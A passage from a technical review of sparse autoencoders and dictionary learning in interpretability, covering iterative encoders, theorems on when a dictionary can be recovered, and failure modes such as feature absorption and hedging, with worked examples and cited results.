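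A low cosine between an SAE latent's encoder and decoder weights therefore does not prove that the latent is faulty, but it does mean that the two directions are not interchangeable. Steering, which adds a direction to the activation to change a model's behaviour, should use the atom. In the example, adding the probe (1, −4/3) is the same as adding 2.78 times the first atom and subtracting 2.22 times the second, so it would suppress the second feature almost as much as it strengthens the first.

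Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found this pattern in language models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They compared a range of directions. At one end was the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts, such as true and false statements. At the other was the same difference adjusted for how activations vary in general, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in every model, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference of averages than the best direction for detecting the concept.

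The two-direction account predicts this. If the groups differ in only one feature, the difference of their averages points along that feature's atom, and the adjustment turns it towards the exact probe. If they also differ in other features, the plain difference includes those too, and some adjustment should help steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the plain difference, but the gain shrank or disappeared when the texts in the two groups were matched. The gain also depended on the layer and on how Sadeghi and Becker applied the direction, so other explanations remain possible.

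### LISTA

The usual remedy for the amortisation gap is to let the encoder revise its first estimate of the code. Researchers knew before SAEs that a single pass was a weakness. *Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) describes predictive sparse decomposition, a 2008 method that trains a one-pass encoder alongside a dictionary. Unlike an SAE, the method learns its dictionary using a search, which finds a code that both reconstructs the image and stays close to the encoder's prediction. The encoder replaces the search only after training.

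In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010), the same two researchers traced the crude codes of such encoders to their inability to explain away a redundant feature. Their solution was the learned iterative soft thresholding algorithm, or LISTA. It starts from the ISTA update, which one can write as

z ← h(Wx + Sz)

where h is soft thresholding. In ISTA, W is ηDᵀ and S is the identity matrix minus ηDᵀD. The first term is the one-pass reading, and the second corrects it for the features already in the code.

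In the three-vector example with η = 2/3, every entry of S is 1/3. After the first iteration, ISTA has a coefficient of 1.60 for the first feature and zero for the others. The correction then raises the second feature's reading from −0.33 to 0.20, so the second feature enters the code at the second iteration.

LISTA keeps this form but fixes the number of updates and learns W, S and the thresholds. Gregor and LeCun trained a dictionary on small patches of natural images and used a slow, accurate algorithm to find the best code for each patch. They then trained LISTA to predict those codes. The table shows the squared error of the predictions.

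| Encoder | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with soft thresholding | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 update | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 updates | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA, 7 updates | 0.52 | 1.62 |

A single LISTA update halved the one-pass encoder's error. FISTA, a faster version of ISTA with no learned parts, needed 18 iterations to match that update with 100 atoms and 35 iterations with 400. The patches had 100 pixels, so only the 400-atom dictionary had more atoms than dimensions. Errors with that dictionary were higher throughout and fell more slowly as the number of updates grew.

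Gregor and LeCun attribute LISTA's speed to learning to solve the sparse coding problem for inputs like those in its training data, rather than in general. Running it for more updates than it was trained with won't necessarily bring it closer to the best code. An SAE with a LISTA encoder could therefore still misread unusual combinations of features.

### IHT-SAE

Vompa's IHT-SAE applies the same idea to TopK. It starts with an ordinary TopK code and refines it with a fixed number of rounds of iterative hard thresholding. Each round has its own learned step size and sets negative coefficients to zero.

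The corrections use the decoder's atoms, so the step sizes are the only new parameters. Unlike MP-SAE, which adds one feature per step, IHT-SAE adjusts all coefficients together, and the number of rounds does not depend on k.

The three-vector example needs only two rounds of correction. From (2.5, 0, 0), a first round with a step size of 2/3 gives (2.5, 0.5, 0), and a second with a step size of 2 gives (3, 1, 0). The same two step sizes recover every non-negative code with one or two active features, which no one-pass encoder can do.

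Vompa trained each encoder on activations from the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with k = 32 and four times as many atoms as dimensions. The last two columns show how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation.

| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Added loss, CLIP | Added loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
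| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 rounds | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, four rounds halved the added loss. On Qwen3-4B, they made almost no difference, and further rounds made the results worse. Vompa attributes this to language model activations having a few very large coefficients, which suit a method that removes the largest feature first, while CLIP's coefficients are more even. All the encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance on Qwen3-4B, probably because those few large coefficients account for nearly all of it, so variance explained doesn't show which encoder is better there.

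These tests measure reconstruction, which can improve while an encoder's features get worse, as the experiments with MP-SAEs on SynthSAEBench showed. Vompa did measure the recovery of known features on synthetic data with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, and extra rounds helped IHT-SAE find the right support. The advantage is still unproven on language models.

### Iterative inference on Gemma

The language-model results most favourable to iteration come from BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues introduced alongside their theorem. BeFOND has no trained encoder. It treats each feature as on or off, assigns it a probability of being on, and updates all the probabilities together over several steps. Features with overlapping atoms compete, so a feature becomes less likely as others explain the same part of the activation. BeFOND also uses a different dictionary learning rule, designed to stop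 rare features from learning more slowly than common ones.

On SynthSAEBench, its dictionary matched the true one more closely than those of the other SAEs at every level of superposition, and its score fell only modestly as superposition increased. Removing the competition between features lowered the score, and the drop was larger when features overlapped more. MP-SAEs had fitted interference under similar conditions, but this result shows that not all iterative encoders do.

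Vafaii and colleagues then trained BeFOND on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with up to 524,288 latents. At that width, classifiers using a single BeFOND latent were 78.9% accurate, compared with 77.4% for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same data. On RAVEL, which tests whether changing one attribute of an entity leaves its other attributes unchanged, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748. BeFOND, trained on 50 million tokens, also outperformed the Gemma Scope SAE of the same width on both tests, although that SAE was trained on 8 billion. The differences in accuracy were smaller when classifiers used five latents.

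The extra steps take time. In Mendoza-Smith's tests, a one-pass encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second on a single graphics processor, while orthogonal matching pursuit processed about 13,000. That difference hardly matters to a researcher studying a few thousand activations closely, but it could determine which encoder to use for monitoring a model in use.

Iterative encoding improved results only when combined with a better way of learning the dictionary, as in BeFOND. Vafaii and colleagues also tested a method that estimates its codes iteratively but updates its dictionary with Adam, the standard training algorithm. At the largest width, its single-latent classifiers were 75.1% accurate and it scored 0.685 on RAVEL, both lower than the one-pass SAEs' results.

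## When the dictionary itself can be recovered

Most of the guarantees so far take the dictionary as known. An SAE has to learn its dictionary from activations alone, which is harder because a change in the codes can hide an error in the atoms. For any invertible m-by-m matrix M,

Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z)

so the dictionary DM, with codes M⁻¹z, reconstructs every activation exactly as the original does. Without some restriction on the codes, the activations cannot reveal which dictionary produced them.

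Sparsity is that restriction. Take the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose only one feature is active at a time. If we rotate both atoms by 45 degrees, the activation (3, 0) needs two coefficients, 2.12 and −2.12, instead of one. Most ways of remixing the atoms make the codes less sparse.

Some changes to a dictionary and its codes leave the reconstructed data the same. We can reorder the atoms along with their coefficients, multiply an atom by a nonzero constant and divide its coefficients by the same constant, or reverse the signs of both. Fixing each atom's length at 1 settles the scale, and requiring non-negative codes settles the sign if the true codes are non-negative. The order remains arbitrary, so a "unique" dictionary means one that is unique apart from these changes.

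### Uniqueness from intersecting subspaces

Suppose k = 2, and some activations contain "dog" and "grass" while others contain "dog" and "snow". Each group lies in a plane through the origin. If the atoms are linearly independent, the two planes meet only in the line along the "dog" atom. Another dictionary that explains each of these activations with two atoms has to produce the same planes, and therefore the same line.

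The general proof works the same way. Let T be the number of possible supports, meaning the number of ways to choose k atoms from m.

1. Activations with the same support S lie in the k-dimensional subspace that the atoms in S span.
2. Take a rival dictionary with m atoms that fits equally well. Among (k − 1)T + 1 activations with support S, at least k must also share a support in the rival codes. If those k activations are linearly independent, the two supports span the same subspace.
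3. Intersect the subspaces of several supports that have only one atom in common. The result is a line, and both dictionaries must have an atom along it.

Step 3 needs a condition such as a spark above 2k, because otherwise the subspaces can share more than their common atoms.

An early version of the theorem appears in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006). It requires every support of size k to occur at least k + 1 times, with no accidental linear dependence among the activations. It also requires these conditions to hold for the learned dictionary and its codes, which is awkward because nobody knows in advance what training will produce. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) drops these conditions for the learned dictionary and requires only that it have m atoms and k-sparse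 codes. If such a dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly, it is the true dictionary.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that not every support has to occur. It is enough to have a set of supports that meets two conditions. The supports containing any given atom must have no other atom in common, which they call the singleton intersection property, and each atom must belong to the same number of supports. If we arrange the atoms in a circle, the m runs of k neighbouring atoms meet both conditions.

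| Theorem | Supports that must occur | Activations that suffice | Example: m = 10, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | all T | (k + 1)T | 480 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes | all T | (k + 1)T | 480 |
| Hillar and Sommer, one fixed set of codes for every dictionary | all T | kT² | 43,200 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | as few as m | m(k − 1)T + m | 2,410 |

These numbers grow far beyond the size of any dataset. For the Gemma-sized dictionary of 73,728 atoms with k = 20, T is about 10⁷⁹, so even the smallest count in the table exceeds 10⁸⁰ activations. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires only 73,728 different supports here, but each must occur more than T times. A language model's activations may never repeat a 20-atom support exactly.

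The counts are sufficient but not necessary, and are probably much higher than recovery requires. In simulations with small dictionaries, Garfinkle and Hillar found that recovery became nearly certain with a small fraction of the number of activations given in their theorem. For dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* proves that the number of activations need only grow in proportion to the number of atoms, if a fixed share of each code is zero. It leaves overcomplete dictionaries, noise and non-negative codes for later work.

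### The three-vector example again

In the three-vector example, three activations, one along each atom, are enough to recover the dictionary when k = 1. If k = 2 and the only requirement is perfect reconstruction with two atoms, no number of activations is enough. Every pair of atoms spans the whole plane, so intersecting the subspaces doesn't identify the individual atoms.

Requiring the codes to be non-negative does not help recover the dictionary here. If all three atoms are rotated by 30 degrees, they point at 30, 150 and 270 degrees, and the activation (2.5, 0.866) has the code (2.89, 0, 0.58). This code is as sparse and as accurate as the true code (3, 1, 0). The same is true for any other angle, because every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring atoms and can be written as a non-negative combination of them.

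In this example, non-negativity made the *code* unique when the dictionary was known, so a unique code does not imply a unique dictionary. If training minimised the total number of nonzero coefficients, a few activations with only one active feature would distinguish the true dictionary from the turned one, because each of those activations needs one coefficient in the true dictionary and two in the turned one. Garfinkle and Hillar extend their theorem to this objective, but their conditions still exclude the three-vector example at k = 2.

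### Imperfect reconstruction

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise. If both dictionaries reconstruct every activation to within a small error ε, matching atoms differ by at most a constant times ε. Under a somewhat stronger condition, the codes are close too.

But the theorem applies only when ε is below a strict limit. For activations and atoms of length 1 and k = 40, their formulas give a limit of at most 0.037. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M with k = 40 had a typical error of about 0.41, more than ten times that limit. The theorem therefore provides no support for this SAE's dictionary, but the larger error doesn't prove that the dictionary is wrong, because the theorem covers the worst possible noise.

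An SAE also minimises its average error, while the theorem limits the error on every activation. A dictionary could omit a rare feature and still have a low average error.

### Algorithms with guarantees

Even if only one dictionary fits the data, finding it is difficult because the reconstruction multiplies two unknowns, D and z. This makes the objective non-convex, so training can stop at a poor solution. Several research groups have proved that particular methods avoid this problem, but only when the data is very sparse and meets other favorable conditions.

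Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright solved the square case, m = d, in 2012. When D is invertible, each feature's coefficient is a linear function of the activation. That function is zero on most activations because the feature is usually absent. A function that mixes several features is zero less often, so their algorithm looks for linear functions with the smallest L1 norm across the dataset, which is a linear programming problem. With random supports and coefficients, it finds the dictionary when k is at most on the order of √d. They also proved that the dictionary is unique for much denser codes, so in some cases the data determine the dictionary but the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find it.

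Their method doesn't extend to superposition, where no linear function gives a feature's coefficient exactly for all sparse codes.

In 2010, Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass studied the more limited question of when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 objective. If it is, no small change to the dictionary lowers the objective. They proved that on the order of m log m samples are enough for square dictionaries with little overlap between atoms and random codes. The less the atoms overlap, the denser the codes can be. The result doesn't rule out other local minima or provide a way to start near the right one.

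Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra published an algorithm for recovering overcomplete dictionaries in 2014. It connects two activations if their inner product is large, which suggests that they share a feature. Activations that share a feature form a densely connected group, from which the algorithm estimates that feature's atom. In 2015, with Tengyu Ma, they analysed a method much closer to an SAE. It computes each code by taking inner products with the current atoms and applying a hard threshold, then adjusts the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error. If the initial dictionary is close enough to the true one, the method converges to a good approximation of it.

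Both algorithms need k to be at most on the order of √d / log d, and less if the atoms overlap more than random ones. Below this limit, interference is small enough for simple inner products to identify the active features. For Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, √d / log d is about 6, though the actual limit could differ because the constants are unknown. SAEs for this model use higher values of k, such as 20, 80 or 320. The guarantees also assume that features activate nearly independently.

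### K-SVD

In practice, researchers often used Aharon, Elad and colleagues' *K-SVD*, which alternates between improving the codes and improving the atoms.

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find a sparse code for each activation, usually with orthogonal matching pursuit.
2. Choose one atom and collect the activations that use it. From each, subtract the contributions of all the other atoms.
3. Find the single direction that best explains what remains. Make it the new atom, and update its coefficients to match. A singular value decomposition, which gives the method its name, finds both at once.
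4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every atom, then return to step 1.

If each code could contain only one nonzero entry, equal to 1, dictionary learning would be K-means clustering, with atoms as cluster centres. K-SVD extends K-means by letting each activation belong to several clusters with different strengths.

Step 3 cannot increase the error, but the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach the best dictionary. Schnass's *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* gives conditions under which the true dictionary is a local minimum of the K-SVD objective. The atoms must form a tight frame, which means they cover all directions of the space equally, and the coefficients must be drawn at random from a symmetric distribution. Non-negative SAE codes are not symmetric, so this result does not apply to them directly.

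K-SVD is also a poor fit for language models because each round runs a pursuit algorithm on every activation. SAEs avoid this computation, but they need their own recovery theorems.

### Recovery under extreme sparsity

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) studies a simplified SAE whose encoder reuses the dictionary, with no biases and no sparsity penalty. It proves that the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error when features are so sparse that almost every activation contains at most one, and no two atoms have a positive inner product. The paper also states that this minimum is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

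As the previous section showed, an encoder that reuses such a dictionary is accurate when one feature is active alone, but negative interference lowers its outputs when several are active. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with the same three vectors at 120 degrees. When the true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), even though the dictionary is correct.

The condition on inner products limits how many features can satisfy it. In d dimensions, at most 2d nonzero vectors can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative. Gemma-2-2B could therefore have no more than 4,608 such features, far fewer than the 73,728 atoms in the example dictionary. Cui and colleagues' own synthetic experiment had 200 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 could satisfy the condition.

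They also state more broadly that the true dictionary minimises the error at any level of sparsity if its atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons and the SAE has at least as many latents as features. The three-vector example contradicts this when there are four latents. Atoms at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, while the three true atoms reconstruct (2.5, 0.866) as (2.5, 0). In general, a ReLU SAE with 2d latents can reconstruct every input by using the positive and negative directions of any d perpendicular axes. Without a sparsity penalty or a limit on k, the objective does not favour the true atoms.

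Their synthetic experiment does support the general role of sparsity, because each latent responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser. On Pythia-160M, they also tested a modified loss that weights some activation dimensions more than others. With this loss, a language model could describe the latents better, and the average score for its descriptions rose by 3.8 percentage points. That is evidence that the latents became easier to interpret, but Pythia has no known true features against which to check recovery.

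### Recovery with controlled activation frequencies

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves a more ambitious theorem about a training method called bias adaptation, which sets a target for how often each latent should activate. The algorithm lowers the bias of a latent that activates too often and raises the bias of one that almost never activates.

A latent with a low bias responds only to activations that already point roughly in its direction. Some feature is likely to be more common among these activations than in the data as a whole. Each update turns the latent towards an average of the activations it responds to, and so towards that feature, because the other features vary and their contributions mostly cancel.

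Chen and colleagues proved that this process recovers every feature in a simplified setting. Only the latents' directions change during training, the biases stay fixed, and the SAE's output is so small that the latents don't affect one another. They assume the following about the data:

- Feature directions are random.
- The number of active features stays bounded as the total number of features grows.
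- Features have similar frequencies, up to logarithmic factors, and are not too weak when active.
- Any two features rarely occur together. Among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contains any other must be far below 1/√m.

The theorem also requires a very wide SAE. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of latents must be at least m^1.5, which is 20 million for 73,728 features. With three equally strong features per activation, the requirement rises to at least m^2.5, or more than a trillion. These numbers are so large partly because of the simplification that latents don't affect one another. When they do, a latent that has learned a feature removes it from the remaining error, so other latents are less likely to learn it too. In simulations of this case, far fewer latents were enough.

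The limit on co-occurrence seems to be real. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on 256 synthetic features in 48 dimensions, with three features active at a time. Recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

The version for language models divides the latents into groups with different target activation frequencies, so that some could learn common features and others rare ones. On three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, SAEs trained this way with about 66,000 latents reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and needed little tuning. The theorem doesn't cover this grouped version.

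### Features that occur together

The most serious problem for recovery in language is that features depend on one another. Suppose two features are always active together, such as a rare name and the only topic in which it appears. Every support that contains one atom contains the other, so intersecting subspaces can isolate the plane they span but not the two atoms. More data of the same kind would not help. If their strengths also keep a fixed ratio, a single atom can replace both, and the activations contain no evidence of two separate features.

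One-way implication causes a similar failure and is much more common. Every golden retriever is a dog, so suppose a "golden retriever" feature is active only when "dog" is. Let the atoms be (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "golden retriever", and take an activation of (3, 1). If we replace the second atom with (0.6, 0.8), which mixes in some "dog", the code changes from (3, 1) to (2.25, 1.25), but it still reconstructs the activation perfectly and still has two nonzero entries. The codes for activations that contain other dogs don't change.

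The data can therefore determine the "dog" atom but determine the "golden retriever" atom only up to some multiple of "dog". Requiring non-negative codes doesn't remove this freedom, because subtracting some "dog" from the "golden retriever" atom only increases the "dog" coefficient.

Implication also violates the assumptions of the theorem by Nelson and colleagues on when two SAEs must agree. They describe one assumption as ruling out atoms that always occur together, but their formal condition is stricter. It requires that, for every atom, two random supports have a nonzero chance of sharing that atom and no other. "Golden retriever" fails this condition because any two supports that contain it also share "dog".

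A feature that is active on every token is an extreme case, because it is active whenever any other feature is. Every other atom can then be determined only up to adding some multiple of this feature's atom. This ambiguity remains unless the feature's strength is constant, in which case the SAE's bias can represent it.

A sparsity penalty favors some dictionaries over others that fit equally well, but it may not favor the true one. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that in an optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty, no feature is active only when another feature is active. The true "golden retriever" atom breaks this rule because it is active only when the "dog" atom is, so the penalty favors replacing these atoms, as the next section explains.

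If the dependence has exceptions, the dictionary can be unique again. Activations with "golden retriever" but not "dog" would separate the two atoms if there were enough of them and little enough noise. Strong but imperfect co-occurrence therefore mainly raises the number of samples needed for uniqueness, though it can still make a particular algorithm fail. For m = 73,728 features, Chen and colleagues' limit of 1/√m is about 0.4%, while the golden retriever atoms that Choi and colleagues found in CLIP occurred together on at least 32% of the images that activated either one.

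### Rare features and an unknown m

A rare feature doesn't make the dictionary ambiguous in principle, but observing it alongside enough different features takes more data. A feature that appears once in 100 million tokens would occur about 80 times in the 8 billion tokens used to train one of the Gemma Scope SAEs. That might be enough to estimate its direction if the feature were strong and the other features in those activations varied, but the feature would have almost no effect on the average reconstruction error. Chen and colleagues' recovery theorem also assumes that features occur with similar frequencies, so its guarantee would not apply even if the dictionary were unique.

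The size of the dictionary matters more, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, so every SAE's width is a guess. If the guess is too low, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem implies that the dictionary cannot fit every activation closely, so in principle the problem would show up in the error. If the guess is too high, the extra atoms can represent mixtures or duplicates without reducing accuracy, and they may remain even with more data.

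When an SAE has more atoms than the true dictionary, Garfinkle and Hillar's result can still guarantee that it contains some of the true atoms. If each atom belongs to r of the supports used in the proof, each surplus atom reduces the number of guaranteed true atoms by r − 1. With the circular arrangement, r equals k. For 73,728 true atoms and k = 20, an SAE with 1,000 surplus atoms is guaranteed to contain at least 54,728 of the true ones, but the guarantee covers none once the SAE has about 5% too many atoms. Better arrangements of supports can reduce r to 2, and the guarantee then covers some true atoms until the SAE has twice as many atoms as the true dictionary.

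Chen and colleagues handle an unknown m by using a weaker definition of recovery. Their uniqueness theorem allows another dictionary to split a true feature into several atoms, as long as some positive combination of those atoms reproduces the original direction. Under their conditions on sparsity and co-occurrence, the smallest dictionary that fits is nearly unique, and larger dictionaries that fit are refinements of it. This agrees with the common observation that wider SAEs split broad features into narrower ones.

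The choice of dictionary width determines which features an interpreter sees. Dorrell shows that, under an L1 penalty, each distinct direction in the data gets its own atom in the limit of a very wide dictionary. Such a dictionary lists the activations themselves rather than the features that combine to form them.

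## How training can prefer a wrong dictionary

When one feature implies another, the activations do not determine the narrower feature's atom, so which candidate the SAE learns depends on the sparsity penalty. The penalty can be lower for a wrong candidate, so even an SAE that minimises its objective perfectly may not learn the true dictionary.

### The parent and child calculation

The "dog" and "golden retriever" atoms from earlier are (1, 0) and (0, 1). We call the first feature the parent and the second its child. Each feature now has strength 1 when active, so a golden retriever produces the activation (1, 1) and any other dog produces (1, 0).

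| Dictionary | Code for a golden retriever | L1 norm | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Merged: (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly and give other dogs the same code. The merged dictionary differs only in being sparser.

Training can reach the merged dictionary without passing through anything worse. Replace the child's atom with (δ, 1), rescaled to length 1. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the L1 norm for a golden retriever is

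1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. The true dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum. The tilt stops at δ = 1, because a larger δ would need a negative "dog" coefficient.

If the features vary in strength, they merge only partially. For the activation (3, 1), the merged dictionary gives the code (2, 1.41). This lowers the L1 norm from 4 to 3.41, but the "dog" latent stays on, with a coefficient of 2 instead of 3.

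A fixed limit on k rewards merging for a different reason. A merged atom leaves room for another latent to be active. If k were large enough for every active feature, the true dictionary would reconstruct the activations perfectly, and merging could not improve the reconstruction.

### Absorption in toy data and Gemma

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this failure "feature absorption". On some inputs that contain the parent feature, the parent's latent does not fire, and in its place fires a more specific latent whose atom includes the parent's direction.

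They first trained an SAE with four latents on four synthetic features at right angles to each other. It recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When one feature could appear only alongside another, the SAE learned the merged dictionary for that pair and still recovered the other two.

Absorption weakened but did not disappear when the data were less regular. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fell to 0.22 on an input where both features had strength 1. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fell only to 0.67.

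The first letters of words allow a similar test on a real model, because the correct answer is known for every token. Chanin and colleagues compared the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled activations, and found that no SAE matched the probes on this task.

One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that detected "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81 but didn't fire on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching this latent off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when the probe's direction was first removed from the atom. The model was therefore using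 the "starts with S" direction contained in the "short" atom.

To measure how common this is, they took the tokens that a probe classified correctly and counted cases where all the main latents for that letter were inactive and one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs, though a later section describes parent features returning in very large SAEs. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The measurement also stops at layer 17, because after that Gemma moves the letter information to a different token.

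Absorption also appeared in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. The synthetic example for this case used BatchTopK with k = 2, but the data averaged 2.14 active features, so a slightly too low k may have contributed to the absorption.

### Splitting and hedging

Researchers sometimes use "splitting" and "absorption" loosely for any change that comes with a wider dictionary. The table separates them from hedging, which decreases as the dictionary gets wider.

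| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Several narrow latents replace one broad latent | The broad latent remains but misses some cases, which narrower latents cover | A latent for one feature also contains part of another feature that has no latent |
| Cause | Sparsity | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Required relation | A broad feature with narrower cases | One feature implies another | Any correlation |
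| In a wider SAE | More common | More common | Less common |

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023, when a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became separate latents for cases such as digits and letters as the dictionary in their SAEs grew. In their study of absorption, Chanin and colleagues found a milder case in Gemma, where one latent detected words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another detected those beginning with a capital "L". Adding the second latent to a classifier raised its F1 by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. This splitting does little harm, because the two latents together still cover the letter. Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad latent looks complete until someone checks the inputs where it doesn't fire.

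Sparsity can also merge independent features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this composition, as when one latent represents "red triangle". With three colours and three shapes, six atoms are enough to describe each object using two latents, one for its colour and one for its shape, but a dictionary with an atom for each of the nine combinations needs only one latent per object. The paper also cites a finding that when an SAE's dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts, while the rest represented concepts like those of the smaller SAE more sparsely.

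Hedging occurs when the dictionary has too few atoms. Suppose golden retrievers appear on 10% of inputs and other dogs on 30%, and the SAE has only one latent. An atom along "dog" leaves an average squared error of 0.1, because it misses the "golden retriever" component on a tenth of the inputs. Turning the atom about 17 degrees towards "golden retriever" lowers the error to 0.07. Setting k too low also favours mixed atoms like this one, but because it limits the number of active latents rather than the number of atoms.

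Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on two synthetic features at right angles.

| Relation between the features | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| Independent | The first feature only |
| Second implies first | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | The same mixture under a weak L1 penalty; the first feature only under a strong one |
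| Negatively correlated | The first minus some of the second |

A stronger penalty removed only the mixture caused by positive correlation. That mixture makes the latent also fire on inputs that contain only the second feature, which the penalty discourages. The other two mixtures don't make the latent fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage them. When the SAE had two latents, it learned both correlated features correctly.

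Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by training SAEs on 250 million tokens, adding 64 latents and training on another 250 million. If an old atom contained part of a feature that had just gained its own latent, the old atom should lose that part. They measured how far the old atoms moved along the new atoms' directions, relative to a copy of the SAE trained for just as long without the extra latents. They then subtracted the movement along random directions. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much greater at 4,096 and below, and it never reached zero.

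The trend with width is stronger evidence than the failure to reach zero. New atoms tend to point in directions where activations vary most, and two training runs may ordinarily differ more along those directions than along random ones.

### What Matryoshka SAEs change

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains several nested dictionaries at once. If the sizes are m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must the first m₂, and so on. The loss is the sum of these reconstruction errors, plus any sparsity penalties.

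In the parent and child example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "dog" atom. On a golden retriever, this dictionary's squared error is 1 if the "dog" latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption would therefore raise this dictionary's error even though it makes the full code sparser.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on a synthetic tree of features in 20 dimensions. In an ordinary SAE, parent latents were inactive when their children were active, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with little overlap between them. On Gemma-2-2B, at an average of 40 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones. They also did better on sparse probing and on removing a chosen concept without disturbing others. However, their reconstruction was slightly worse, and they took modestly longer to train.

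The less visible drawback is hedging. A small inner dictionary has too few atoms, so tilting the "dog" atom towards "golden retriever" can lower the dictionary's error, as in the calculation above. The hedging study by Chanin and colleagues confirmed that Matryoshka SAEs hedge more than ordinary ones. Adjusting how much each nested dictionary counts in the loss gave a better balance, but both problems remained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features reappear at different sparsity levels.

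### When training gets stuck

Better optimisation cannot fix absorption or hedging, because both lower the training loss. Training can also stop at a dictionary with a higher loss than the true one. On synthetic data, comparing the two dictionaries' losses shows which problem occurred. For example, in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment with k set too low, the learned dictionary had a lower error than the true one, so the objective caused the failure.

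Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study how training gets stuck. They simplify the loss by treating each feature as if it always appears alone. Once we fix which features activate which latents, the simplified loss is biconvex, meaning that it is convex in the dictionary when the encoder is fixed and convex in the encoder when the dictionary is fixed, but not convex in both together. Changing which features activate which latents gives another biconvex piece of the loss.

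Such a loss can have partial minima, where neither changing only the dictionary nor slightly changing only the encoder reduces the loss. A partial minimum is spurious if a better solution exists elsewhere. Their example has two equally common features at right angles and two latents. The first latent responds to both features and has the atom (½, ½). The second is dead, meaning it never fires, so the gradient does not change it. The total error is 1, although one latent per feature would reduce it to 0.

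They also state that spurious partial minima exist for every achievable assignment that gives each feature one latent and puts at least two features on the same latent. This claim is too strong. If one feature in their example is more common than the other, no partial minimum keeps both on the first latent, because alternately improving the atom and the encoder turns that latent towards the more common feature. Even with equal frequencies, the latent can turn towards either feature without raising the error, so the example lies on a plateau rather than at a strict minimum.

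The usual remedy for dead latents is resampling, which restarts them in directions that the SAE reconstructs poorly. On Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE with 131,072 latents reached a lower final loss with resampling than without it. This supports the idea that ordinary training gets stuck, but a lower loss does not show that the resampled latents are true features.

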